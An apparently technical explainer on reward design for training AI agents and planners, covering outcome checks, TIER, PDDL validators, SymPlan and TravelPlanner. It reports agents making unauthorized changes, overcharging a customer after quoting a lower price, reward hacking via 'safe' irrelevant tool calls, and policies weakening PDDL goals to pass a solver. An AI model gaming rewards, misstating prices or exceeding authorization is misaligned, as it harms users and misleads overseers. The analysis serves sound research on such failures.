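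*τ²-Bench* (2025) has separate checks for the database, the information given to the customer, required actions, and anything easier to express in ordinary language. Its developers also reviewed simulated runs for tasks with more than one solution. Separate checks let a developer test only the facts that matter, although checks on required actions can bring back the problems of a reference plan.

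### Damage that the goal does not mention

The broken lid is an unwanted side effect. A developer could add "the lid is intact" to the goal, but would also have to think of the table, the cup's handle and everything else the robot might damage. For coding agents, *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term *harmful success* for a run that completes an ordinary request but also does harm, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The user may never notice, because the requested work is done.

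Such side effects are fairly common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks with ordinary, harmless instructions. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent changed something the user had not authorized it to change. Among the runs that achieved the goal, the figure was 12.8%, so keeping only the successful runs would lower the rate only slightly. An outcome reward that checked only the goal would give full marks to every successful run, including those with unauthorized changes.

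One remedy is to check the changes as well as the goal. If Δ is the set of all changes the agent made and *P* is the set of changes it was allowed to make, a simple version is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[G \subseteq s_T]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\Delta \subseteq P]$$

For the apple and the cup, *P* could include the positions of the robot and the two objects, and whether the box is open or closed. This rule gives the right score to all six plans in the table. The developer no longer has to foresee each kind of damage, since any change outside *P* counts against the plan. But *P* must be wide enough to allow valid plans the developer hasn't thought of, and the simulator must record the damage. The program should also check every change along the way, not just the difference between the first and last states. For example, if an agent emails the wrong person and then deletes its own copy, the recipient still has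 the message.

Some harm leaves no trace in the state. In another of Cao and colleagues' airline cases, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, obtained consent, and then charged $209. The agent passed because the stored end state contained the same upgrade and the same charge. Only the conversation showed that the customer had agreed to a lower price.

Across the shop and airline tasks, GPT-5 judged that between 27% and 78% of each model's successful runs broke at least one of six conditions, such as following company rules and reporting data accurately. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% of them, though this doesn't measure how many violations it missed.

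Some violations are less serious than an unauthorized charge. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect τ²-bench score. One frequent violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the instructions without necessarily affecting anyone. All these studies tested finished models, so they measure what an outcome check misses, not how much worse a model becomes when trained with such a check.

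Yao and colleagues had warned that passing a τ-bench task might be necessary but not sufficient for good service, because an agent can make a return without asking the customer to confirm it and still pass. The $186 booking shows that an agent can also give good service and fail.

### TIER: points for legal calls and for the right answer

Even a perfectly accurate outcome reward gives every failed plan the same score, so in training, a policy that made one small mistake in a six-step plan learns no more than one that produced gibberish. Kulkarni and colleagues designed TIER (Trajectory-Invariant Execution Rewards) to distinguish between failures without using a reference plan. Its checks rely on each tool's *schema*, which describes the tool's name, its parameters and the type of value each parameter takes.

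| Part | How the policy earns the points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The program can parse the sequence of calls | 1 |
| Schema: names | Every tool exists | 1 |
| Schema: parameters | 1 minus 0.25 for each mismatch, but not below 0 | 1 |
| Schema: types | 1 minus 0.25 for each value of the wrong type, but not below 0 | 1 |
| Execution | Every call runs without an error | 1 |
| Answer | The final output matches the stored answer | 5 |

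The program adds the points and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{TIER}} = \frac{R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{schema}} + R_{\text{execution}} + R_{\text{answer}}}{10}$$

If the format is wrong, the whole reward is zero. If the policy calls a tool that doesn't exist, it loses all three schema points, because the program has no schema to check that call against.

One of Kulkarni and colleagues' example tasks is to find Japanese restaurants in San Diego with a rating above 4.2. The policy scores 1.0 if it finds the restaurants and then filters them by cuisine and rating, in either order. A plan that makes three legal calls but filters for Italian restaurants scores 0.5. If the policy gets one parameter name wrong and the call fails, it scores 0.375, assuming the program counts a single mismatch. A plan that calls an invented tool scores 0.1.

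The answer has a large weight because, with lower weights, the policy learned to make well-formed calls that ran without errors but gave wrong answers, and training stalled. The GRPO formula helps explain why. In a group with one correct plan, three legal plans with wrong answers, and four plans that call invented tools, the advantages are +2.10, +0.45 and −0.86 respectively when the answer is worth 5 points. If it were worth only 1 point, they would be +1.34, +0.87 and −0.99, so the update would strengthen each legal plan with a wrong answer almost two-thirds as much as the correct plan.

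But the weight has no effect when none of the rollouts has the right answer. In a group with two legal plans and six that call invented tools, each legal plan gets +1.73, however many points a right answer is worth. This is useful early in training, when the policy is still learning how to call the tools, but harmful if the policy converges on calls that are legal but pointless.

### DepthBench: chains of one to six calls

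To test the reward, Kulkarni and colleagues built DepthBench, a set of 1,710 requests for 163 simulated tools. The tools are deterministic, so the same call always gives the same result. Answerable requests need between one and six calls. Others can't be answered with the available tools, so the right response is to make no call. Some plans are chains, in which each call uses the result of the previous one. In others, several calls feed into one, or one call feeds several. Training used 944 of the requests and testing used the other 766. None of the tools in the training requests appeared in the test, so the policy couldn't succeed by memorising particular tools.

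All the trained models started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and sampled eight rollouts for each task. The outcome-only reward checked the format and the final answer. Qian and colleagues' reward, ToolRL, compared the model's calls with those in a reference plan. The table gives the percentage of test requests that each model solved, with untrained models for comparison.

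| Model | No call | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.47 | 48.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, three examples in the prompt | 88.24 | 85.25 | 72.12 | 59.55 | 69.57 | 57.5 | 50.25 |
| GPT-5, three examples in the prompt | 98.02 | 90.11 | 96.36 | 97.28 | 87.59 | 95 | 60 |
| Trained with outcome only | 98.04 | 94.38 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
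| Trained with ToolRL | 92.16 | 90 | 14.74 | 17.33 | 24.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with TIER | 98.04 | 99.38 | 97.89 | 100 | 93.33 | 90 | 90 |

The outcome-only model solved 94.38% of the one-step requests but only 1.25% of the two-step ones. ToolRL did somewhat better on two to four steps but failed completely on five and six. TIER never fell below 90%. These differences are too large to be explained by a few lucky test questions. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the training with two other versions of the optimization method, and TIER still solved 97.17% and 93.21% of all requests, although one version dropped to 70% on six steps.

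TIER's advantage over outcome-only training was much smaller on other tests. On version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls, TIER scored 68.92%, the outcome-only model 66.30% and the untrained model 64.31%. ToolRL scored 37.27%, and it answered correctly on only 0.81% of the questions where the right response was to make no call.

### How a policy learned to call safe tools

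Kulkarni and colleagues also trained models with parts of the TIER reward removed. They always kept the format and answer points, and spread the weight of the removed parts over the remaining parts.

| Reward | All requests | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 66.15 | 94.38 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format, answer and execution | 63.58 | 87.29 | 12.63 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |
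| Format, answer and schema | 71.28 | 95.21 | 14.74 | 20.00 | 22.22 | 0 | 0 |
| All parts | 98.57 | 99.38 | 97.89 | 100 | 93.33 | 90 | 90 |

Adding points for execution but not for the schema lowered the overall score. Kulkarni and colleagues found in the training logs that the policy was sending most requests to a small set of "safe" tools that nearly always ran without an error. This was reward hacking, since the policy earned the execution points while giving wrong answers.

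The reward favored irrelevant tool calls that ran successfully because many groups contained no right answer. In those groups, a call to the appropriate tool with a wrong parameter earns only the format points, while a working call to an irrelevant tool also earns the execution points. The irrelevant call therefore has the higher advantage, and training makes it more common. The policy then tries the appropriate tool less often and has fewer chances to find the right answer.

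Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the schema points prevent this by distinguishing between calls. That can only be part of the explanation, because a legal call to an irrelevant tool also earns every schema point. Under the full reward, such a call still scores 0.5, while a near miss with the appropriate tool scores 0.375. The schema points do help, because they make the near miss score much higher than a call to an invented tool, which gives the policy an incentive to keep trying.

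The size of the effect is uncertain too. The policy answered 87% of the one-step test requests correctly, so it can't have sent most of them to a few irrelevant tools. The test also used different tools, so the ones the policy had overused in training weren't available. The hack probably affected mainly the harder requests during training and influenced the test results only indirectly, for example by making the policy prefer tools that are easy to call.

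### Was the outcome reward really to blame?

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards fail on longer plans because they give no guidance about intermediate steps. The cause may instead have been a lack of successful rollouts, since the untrained model solved none of the requests with two or more steps and the outcome-only model therefore began with almost no successes to learn from. A developer can also fix that without changing the reward.

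The case for this comes from Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* contains both successes and failures is

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model solves a hard task in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 34% in a group of 8 attempts and 81% in a group of 32. Pu and colleagues therefore used groups of 32 to train a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which the agent writes and runs code over dozens of turns. The reward was 1 if the final state passed every test for the task and 0 otherwise. Success on new tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%.

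They then changed one setting at a time. Cutting the groups to eight lowered the result by 16.4 points, although this also meant training on a quarter as many rollouts. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of tests passed lowered it by only 1.8 points. Each version had a single training run, so the smaller difference may well be chance. But an outcome reward can clearly teach long plans, since the model reached about 63% even with groups of eight.

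*Composition-RL* (2026) provides similar evidence. It joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and rewarded only the final answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 73.73% of three-problem chains, compared with 46.42% after training on single problems.

In both experiments, the models could already solve some of the tasks before that training, unlike Qwen3-8B on DepthBench. Larger groups do not help when the success rate is exactly zero. But Qwen3-8B solved 72% of the two-step requests when its prompt contained three worked examples. If every task had that success rate, about 93% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. Kulkarni and colleagues could have started reinforcement learning from a policy that had already learned from a few worked examples. Without that comparison, their results show that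 TIER can start a policy learning from a zero success rate, but not that outcome rewards fail on long plans in general.

Their explanation for ToolRL's failure is also doubtful. They blame the penalty for valid plans that differ from the reference, and such plans are more common at greater depth. But a chain of two dependent calls has only one possible order, and ToolRL solved only 14.74% of the two-step requests. The reward with format, answer and schema points, which never uses a reference plan, had nearly the same results as ToolRL at every depth from two steps upwards. So something other than penalising alternatives can also produce this pattern, and the penalty may not be the main cause of ToolRL's failure.

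Kulkarni and colleagues chose TIER's weights in preliminary trials, then ran all the baselines themselves with the same training settings. This controlled the comparison, but ToolRL might have done better with settings chosen for it. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, models trained with ToolRL's reward did better than untrained ones, but here the reward left the model 27 points worse on BFCL. The two sets of experiments used different models and training data. All the TIER experiments used one model size, so they don't show whether a larger model, which would succeed more often at the start of training, would need the extra points.

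### What TIER still needs

TIER doesn't need a reference plan, but it still needs a stored answer for every training task, and half of the reward depends on that answer. This suits questions with one correct answer. If a user asks for a good restaurant nearby, the program will reject any suggestion except the stored one, even if the policy used legal calls to find another good restaurant.

Stored answers aren't always available either. Kulkarni and colleagues wanted to train with TIER on two larger collections of tool-use examples, but these contained calls without their results. They built a substitute that returned the arguments of each legal call, and counted a call as correct if its required arguments matched those in the published example. So for these collections, the answer part was again a comparison with a reference plan, though a more lenient one.

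Running the plan also adds a source of error that comparing texts doesn't have. If a server crashes during a rollout, the scoring program may find no result and score a good plan as a failure. Pu and colleagues removed rollouts from the group before computing the advantages, but only when the system itself was at fault. They kept the score of 0 when the policy's own code ran out of memory or never finished.

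The simulated tools in DepthBench never fail in this way, and calling them costs nothing. Real tools can be slow, return different results on different days, charge for each call or make changes that nobody can undo. Training with groups of eight could mean booking the same hotel room eight times. A developer therefore needs a copy of the booking system to train on, or a model of what each action requires and changes.

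## Checking every step against a formal model of the task

A formal model of a task lists the facts that describe the world and, for each action, the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action changes. A program can use this model to check a plan and find the exact step where the plan fails, without a simulator or a live booking system.

### The box in a planning language

Most planning researchers write these models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a community standard since 1998. A PDDL task has two files, which *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) defines precisely. The *domain file* describes the types of object, the kinds of fact and the actions. The *problem file* lists the objects in one task, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. A fact that must hold before an action is a *precondition*,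 and the changes the action makes are its *effects*.

For the apple and the cup, the problem file has four initial facts: the apple is on the table, the cup is on the table, the gripper is empty and the box is closed. The goal is again that both objects are in the box. The domain file needs three actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts it adds | Facts it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open box | The gripper is empty and the box is closed | The box is open | The box is closed |
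| Take *x* | The gripper is empty, and *x* is on the table or in the open box | The gripper holds *x* | The gripper is empty; *x* is where it was |
| Put *x* | The gripper holds *x* and the box is open | *x* is in the box; the gripper is empty | The gripper holds *x* |

In PDDL, the last row looks like this:

```
(:action put
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (box-open))
  :effect (and (in-box ?x) (gripper-empty)
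               (not (holding ?x))))
```

To describe a robot with two grippers, the developer changes the model's facts about grippers. The ten additional orders from the earlier example then become valid without anyone writing them down, because the model contains no list of acceptable plans.

### What VAL does with the five plans

Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe a validator of that name. They first built it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. For a plan with actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ and an initial state *s*₀, the basic check is

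$$\text{pre}(a_i)\subseteq s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i = \big(s_{i-1}\setminus \text{del}(a_i)\big)\cup \text{add}(a_i), \qquad G\subseteq s_m$$

The program checks that each action's preconditions hold in the current state, then removes and adds facts to get the next state. If every step passes and the last state contains the goal *G*, the plan is valid.

Plans R and A both pass. They go through different states, but each action is legal when the robot reaches it, and both objects end up in the box. In plan B, the robot can legally take the apple, but its second action, putting the apple in the box, is illegal because the box is still closed. VAL can report this unmet precondition, and it can also suggest repairs for flawed plans. Plan C has six legal steps but ends with the apple in the gripper, so VAL reports an unmet goal. VAL also rejects the impossible sequence that the partial order allowed.

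Plan D fails more trivially, because it includes breaking a lid and the domain file has no action for that.

He and colleagues also set two kinds of exercise in which passing VAL was not enough. In one, the model received part of a plan and had to fill in the rest, keeping the given actions in their positions. In the other, it received a plan's actions in scrambled order and had to put them in order without adding or omitting any. If the scrambled actions are R's five, both R and A are correct answers. In the completion exercise, only R is correct if the given part has "put cup" as the fifth action. A developer can therefore word an exercise so that only the reference plan passes, even when the validator accepts any valid plan.

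### Turning VAL's findings into a reward

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) ran VAL on every rollout and converted the result into a number, which they used as the reward for reinforcement learning.

| What VAL finds | Reward |
|---|---|
| Every step is legal and the plan reaches the goal | +1 |
| Every step is legal but the plan misses the goal | +0.1 |
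| A precondition doesn't hold | −0.1 |
| The text is not a well-formed plan, or validation fails in some other way | 0 |

The rewards in the last two rows are in the wrong order. A plan with nineteen legal steps and one illegal one scores −0.1, while a string of random characters scores 0. Plan B, which needs only one more action, therefore scores lower than random characters. By the same rule, an empty plan should earn +0.1, since it contains no illegal step. These gaps are small compared with the +1 for success, but GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so they can produce a full-sized update when no rollout succeeds.

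This probably did little damage in the experiment, because Belcamino and colleagues began reinforcement learning with a policy that had already learned from examples and produced valid plans 51.9% of the time. Such a policy should rarely have written malformed text. The same reward would be riskier for an untrained policy, which fails more often and in more ways. Scoring malformed text at, say, −0.2 would remove the problem.

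The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Its training data was 40,000 problems from ten domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, each with a plan from a conventional planning program. After three supervised passes, the model solved 82.9% of new problems from the same domains. A version trained with one supervised pass and one pass of reinforcement learning on validator rewards, with three rollouts per problem, solved 78.1%.

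The comparison is harder to interpret because the two versions wrote their plans in different notations. The reinforcement learning version used a compact notation that omits step numbers and brackets. Three supervised passes in that notation reached only 72.2%, so the validator reward did better than further supervised training under similar conditions. Reinforcement learning needed no further reference plans, but each pass took roughly five times as long as a supervised pass.

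The average hides large differences between domains:

| Domain | Compact notation, three supervised passes | Compact notation, one supervised pass and one with VAL rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 4% | 92% |
| Satellite | 16% | 34% |
| Parking | 62% | 14% |
| Average of all ten | 72.2% | 78.1% |

Belcamino and colleagues interpret the Parking result as a sign that validator rewards can hurt performance in some domains. The result may instead reflect a weak starting policy. After one supervised pass, the model with the standard notation solved only 10% of Parking problems. If the compact version was about as weak, nearly three-quarters of its groups of three attempts would have contained no success, leaving it little to learn from. Each version was trained only once, so some of the changes in results could also be due to chance.

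### Legal steps that lead nowhere

Belcamino and colleagues then tested all versions on 500 problems from two domains not in the training data, Rover and Briefcase. No version solved any of them. The plans were well formed and rarely broke a precondition, but they went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

The reward gives a legal plan that wanders without reaching the goal +0.1, more than it gives a plan that heads straight for the goal but makes one mistake. But the reward can't have caused the wandering, because the models with only supervised training wandered too. Reinforcement learning also covered only the ten familiar domains, so the experiment shows that training with validator rewards in one set of domains didn't carry over to others. It didn't test training with them in the new domain. Such training is feasible because a validator needs only problem files, not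 reference plans. A policy that never succeeds would still need some help to start learning, because a group of aimless legal plans would all score +0.1 and produce no update.

The zero also came from a very small model. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave 360 new PDDL problems to large general-purpose models and checked every plan with VAL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 after the researchers replaced all the names with random strings. Its weakest domains included Rovers, where it solved 16 of 45 problems and one conventional planner solved 34.

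### SymPlan: points for goals, a penalty for illegal steps

Belcamino and colleagues' reward doesn't distinguish between a legal plan that achieves nine of ten goals and one that achieves none. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymPlan, a system for household robots that uses a reward that does make this distinction. SymPlan's tasks are written in the Behavior Domain Definition Language (BDDL), which resembles PDDL but contains only the objects, the initial facts and the goal. The actions come from a separate library, with 14 actions for a set of 100 tasks and 34 for a set of 1,000.

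A small program, the engine, works through each plan in milliseconds. If a step breaks a precondition, the engine records an error and continues with the next step. At the end it computes *g*, the share of goal facts that hold, and the reward is

$$R = -0.5 + 2.5\,g \;-\; \mathbf{1}[\text{any illegal step}] \;+\; 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[g=1]$$

A legal plan that meets every goal scores 2.5, and a plan that meets every goal with an illegal step along the way scores 1.5. (The full reward also includes a penalty for bad formatting and, for fully correct plans, a term that favours short responses.)

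Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on plans that a larger model had written and the engine had accepted. They then trained it on this reward with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They tested on 97 held-out tasks from BEHAVIOR-1000, each with a one-armed and a two-armed robot. The last column gives the engine's error rate.

| Model | All goals met, no illegal step | All goals met | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
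| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 77.3% | 83.0% | 13.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 92.3% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| With the final length rule | 97.3% | 97.3% | 0.2% |

The best large model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 93.8% in the first column. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 15 of SymPlan's 20 points of improvement. The last step added 1.1 points, or about two of the 194 test cases.

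The 97.3% comes from a test scored by the same engine that selected the training plans and computed the rewards, not from a physical simulation. If the engine's model of an action is wrong, the policy can learn the mistake and the engine will score it as correct.

### When leaving out a goal pays

If none of the goal facts hold at the start, a policy that does nothing scores −0.5. A policy that tries and makes an error scores −1.5 + 2.5*g*. The attempt scores higher only if

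$$-1.5 + 2.5\,g > -0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad g > 0.4$$

If a task has five objects to put away, a plan that puts one away but contains an illegal step scores −1.0, so doing nothing scores higher. The deduction is the same for one illegal step as for ten, so after the first, more illegal steps lower the score only if they make the plan miss goals.

The other end of the scale has a similar problem. An incomplete but legal plan scores −0.5 + 2.5*g*. When *g* is above 0.8, this is more than the 1.5 given to a complete plan with an error. The two tie at 0.8, as Shi and colleagues' list of example scores shows. So for any task with at least six goal facts, a legal plan that misses one of them scores higher than a plan that meets them all but has one illegal step.

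Shi and colleagues argue that the reward avoids a "conservatism trap", in which a policy gives up goals to keep its plans free of errors. They base this on the one-point gap between complete plans with and without errors. But that gap only discourages errors and does not discourage dropping goals. A policy that drops its last goal loses that goal's share of the 2.5 points plus the bonus of 0.5. With six goals, this comes to 0.92 points, less than the penalty for an error. To rank every complete plan above every incomplete one, the developer would have to cut the penalty to 0.5 or raise the bonus to 1.

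It isn't obvious that a developer should do so. A real robot may get stuck at an illegal step, in which case a legal plan that puts away five of six objects is more useful than a plan with an illegal step meant to put away all six. Whether the reward ranks the two plans correctly depends on how the engine treats an illegal step.

### Does an illegal step still change the world?

Shi and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the engine handles an illegal step. In the general description, the engine updates the state if the step's preconditions hold, and otherwise logs an error and moves on, which suggests that an illegal step has no effect. But in their gift basket example, a policy that puts an object into a closed basket can still make progress towards the goal, which is possible only if the engine applies the illegal step's effects.

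For plan B, which never opens the box, the difference is three points. If illegal steps have no effect, the apple stays in the gripper, so the robot can't take the cup and the plan scores −1.5. If they take effect, both objects pass through the closed lid and the plan scores 1.5. For plan D, the table is based on the assumption that the domain file contains an action that opens the box by breaking the lid.

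| Plan | What the validator finds | Belcamino and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, illegal steps have no effect | Shi and colleagues, illegal steps take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: the reference plan | Valid | +1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A: cup first, then apple | Valid | +1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B: never opens the box | Illegal second step | −0.1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| C: takes the apple out again | Legal, one goal unmet | +0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
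| D: breaks the lid | Valid | +1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Empty plan | Legal, both goals unmet | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Whether illegal steps take effect also changes how cautious the policy should be. Suppose it can put away five of six objects without error and is unsure about the sixth. Leaving the sixth out earns 1.58. If illegal steps have no effect, a failed attempt earns 0.58, so trying raises the expected reward only if the policy is at least 52% likely to put the object away legally. If illegal steps take effect, a failed attempt still earns 1.5, and the threshold falls to about 8%. An engine that gives illegal steps no effect can therefore make a policy too cautious, while one that lets them take effect rewards plans that no robot could carry out.

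The results show no sign of the trap. Reinforcement learning cut the error rate from 4.1% to 0.2% and raised the share of plans that met every goal from 95.9% to 96.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from making complete plans legal, which the one-point gap encourages. But the policy already met all the goals in most tasks before this stage, so the trade-off between a missing goal and an error seldom arose. It would arise more often with a weaker policy.

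### Errors in the formal model

A validator's verdict is correct only relative to the files it reads. For example, VAL rejects Plan D if the domain file has no action for breaking lids, but for the same reason it also rejects good plans that use an action the developer didn't think of. If the file does include an action for breaking lids, Plan D is valid unless the goal requires an intact lid.

SymPlan's library has an action for breaking things, but its only listed effect is that the object is broken. The box would stay closed, so D would correctly fail when the robot tried to put the apple in, though not because of the damage. Plan C raises a more serious question. Grasping an object has two listed effects: the object moves to the robot, and it's no longer on top of anything. If the engine doesn't also delete the fact that the apple is inside the box, plan C ends with the apple in both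 places and gets full marks.

Such gaps are common when language models write the files. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) reports that missing or wrong preconditions and effects caused most of the errors when its system ran plans in a simulated household. One file, for example, didn't require holding an object before putting it somewhere. In the box task, that omission would make "open box, put apple, put cup" valid, although the robot never picks anything up. The files behind successful runs also contained such mistakes, but no plan exposed them. Reinforcement learning is more likely to expose them, because the policy tries many plans and is rewarded for those that pass the check.

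Missing preconditions let a validator accept bad plans. It can also reject good plans if the problem file omits an initial fact. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the problem file for a delivery omits the road between two places. The file is well formed, but the truck can't move, so a validator would reject every correct plan. Robots that build their own problem files from camera images are especially prone to wrong initial facts. For *UniDomain* (2025), a system that learns PDDL models from demonstrations, errors in locating or identifying objects accounted for 53.4% of planning failures, missing actions or kinds of fact for 33.3%, and misread goals for 13.3%.

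### Goals that nobody wrote by hand

Shi and colleagues also generated BDDL files automatically, from a written instruction and a video of the scene. They tested this on 50 tasks that had official files. The engine could load all 50 new files, but a language model that checked their content accepted only 37. A second model, GPT-5.4, judged that 36 agreed at least partly with the official version.

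Errors in the official file caused some of the disagreements. One instruction asks the robot to take three Easter eggs out of a basket and place them on the lawn next to a single tree. The official goal puts two of the eggs next to the tree and the third next to a shrub, while the automatic version puts all three next to the tree. A policy trained on the official goal would lose points for following the instruction.

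Some of the actions were also generated automatically. When Shi and colleagues moved from 100 to 1,000 tasks, no existing action could satisfy 23 of the requirements in the new goals. A program proposed actions to fill the gaps, a language model reviewed them, and 20 were added to the library. One, called "repair", makes a broken object unbroken. An action designed to produce a goal fact guarantees that the goal is reachable, but whether the action is realistic depends on its preconditions. For example, if "repair" requires no tools or parts, a policy can fix any broken object in one step.

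A language model's review offers limited assurance. In *Text2World* (2025), a model judging whether PDDL domain files contained errors of meaning was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Newer models may do much better at this, but adding more automatic checks has not solved the problem. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues accepted a generated problem file only if it was well formed and fitted the domain, a planner could solve it, VAL confirmed the plan, and a language model found no mismatch with the description. Accepted files could still differ from the reference file in their initial facts or goal, including with the more recent models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

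Unusual requests are harder to translate into a formal model. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to standard planning tasks, such as a rule that the robot must move the yellow block immediately after the red one. This roughly halved the success rate, both when language models wrote the plan directly and when they wrote a formal model for a planner to solve. A request to put the apple and the cup in the box "without damaging anything" adds a similar constraint.

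### When the policy writes the problem

In the systems described so far, the policy writes a plan for a problem that someone else has formalised. A developer can also train the policy to translate the request into PDDL and leave the planning to a conventional planner. If the reward is 1 whenever the planner finds a plan, the policy can increase its reward by writing an easier problem. It could leave the cup out of the goal, or state that both objects are already in the box. In the second case, an empty plan solves the problem as written, and VAL would accept it.

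Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured how often this happens. They trained a model with the reward for solver success, then compared the files it produced with correct files not used in training. A file counted as faithful if it was solvable, its goal and objects matched the original task's, and its actions had the same preconditions and effects.

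| Method | Solvable | Solvable and faithful | Unfaithful share of solvable files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with prompting only | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' full method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training on solver success produced more solvable files than prompting did, but slightly fewer correct ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompted model could make up to six attempts per task. Weakened goals were the most common fault, at 38.4% of the unfaithful files. The trained model may therefore have learned to make its problems easier, although the prompted model also produced many unfaithful files without being trained on this reward.

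In the full method, one model writes the files, predicts whether the planner will solve them, and repairs them using the planner's error messages. The prediction is part of the reward for writing. Zhang and colleagues credit this predictor with much of the improvement in faithfulness, and it gave faithful files a higher average score (0.76) than solvable but unfaithful ones (0.48).

It is unclear why it should, since the predictor learned only from the planner's results, which are the same for both kinds of file. Experiments without the predictor also gave conflicting results on Mystery BlocksWorld, a version of the block-stacking domain with disguised names. In one, the system solved none of the problems, but in another it produced solvable and faithful files for 13% of them.

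Zhang and colleagues could measure faithfulness only because they had a correct PDDL file for every test task. A developer without such files would see only the share of solvable problems. That share was higher under solver-only training, even though fewer of the generated files were correct.

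## Scoring a plan by the constraints it satisfies

A traveller who asks for five days in Colorado for under $2,000 would accept far more itineraries than a developer could store as end states. The developer can instead write rules, such as staying within the budget and putting each dinner in the right city, and count a plan as valid if it breaks none of them.

Let *C* be the list of constraints, and let *c*(plan) be 1 if the plan satisfies constraint *c* and 0 otherwise. A program can turn the results into a score in two basic ways:

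$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{c \in C} c(\text{plan}) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{share}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} c(\text{plan})$$

A plan that satisfies nine constraints out of ten scores 0 under the first formula and 0.9 under the second.

### The rules of TravelPlanner

Much of the research on such rewards uses *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent uses tools to search a fixed database of nearly four million records, and a program checks each itinerary against two lists of constraints.

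| Commonsense constraints, for every trip | User constraints, if the request contains them |
|---|---|
| Everything in the plan exists in the database | Total budget |
| No key information is missing | House rules, such as allowing pets |
| Each day's activities are in that day's city | Type of room |
| The route between cities is reasonable | Cuisine |
| No restaurant appears twice | No flights, or no driving |
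| No attraction appears twice | |
| Means of transport don't conflict | |
| Each stay meets the minimum number of nights | |

Xie and colleagues also paid graduate students to write one itinerary per request. These reference plans prove that each request has a solution, and their cost sets the budget. The program never compares the agent's plan with them, so two itineraries with no hotel or restaurant in common can both get full marks.

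The rules still reflect opinions about travel, which leads to some false rejects. A family that eats breakfast at the same café every morning breaks the rule on restaurants. Flying to a state and then driving around it counts as a conflict, although many people do this with a rental car. The rules may also pass an itinerary that nobody could follow, because none of them covers opening hours or the distance between two sights in the same city. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people's ideas of common sense differ and that the list reflects their own consensus.

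### Most of the rules, or all of them

TravelPlanner divides its constraints into two categories. It reports the share of constraints that plans satisfy, which it calls the *micro* rate, and the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in a category, which it calls the *macro* rate. The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in both categories.

These figures can be far apart. Xie and colleagues wrote a simple program that always picks the cheapest transport, hotel and restaurant. It satisfied 72.0% of the commonsense constraints on the test set, but none of its 1,000 plans satisfied all eight. A likely reason is that it picks the same restaurant for every meal in a city.

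A language model can have the same problem without being especially weak on any one constraint. When GPT-4-Turbo was given all the information it needed in its prompt, it satisfied 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied all of them. If a model meets each of eight constraints independently with probability 0.806, it meets all eight about 18% of the time (0.806⁸). So a moderate error rate on each constraint is enough to explain most of the gap. Only 4.4% of the plans also met every user constraint.

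Rewarding only plans that satisfy every constraint therefore gives a weak policy almost nothing to learn from. If the reward is instead the share of constraints satisfied, the program that picks the cheapest options gets a respectable score even though none of its plans satisfies them all.

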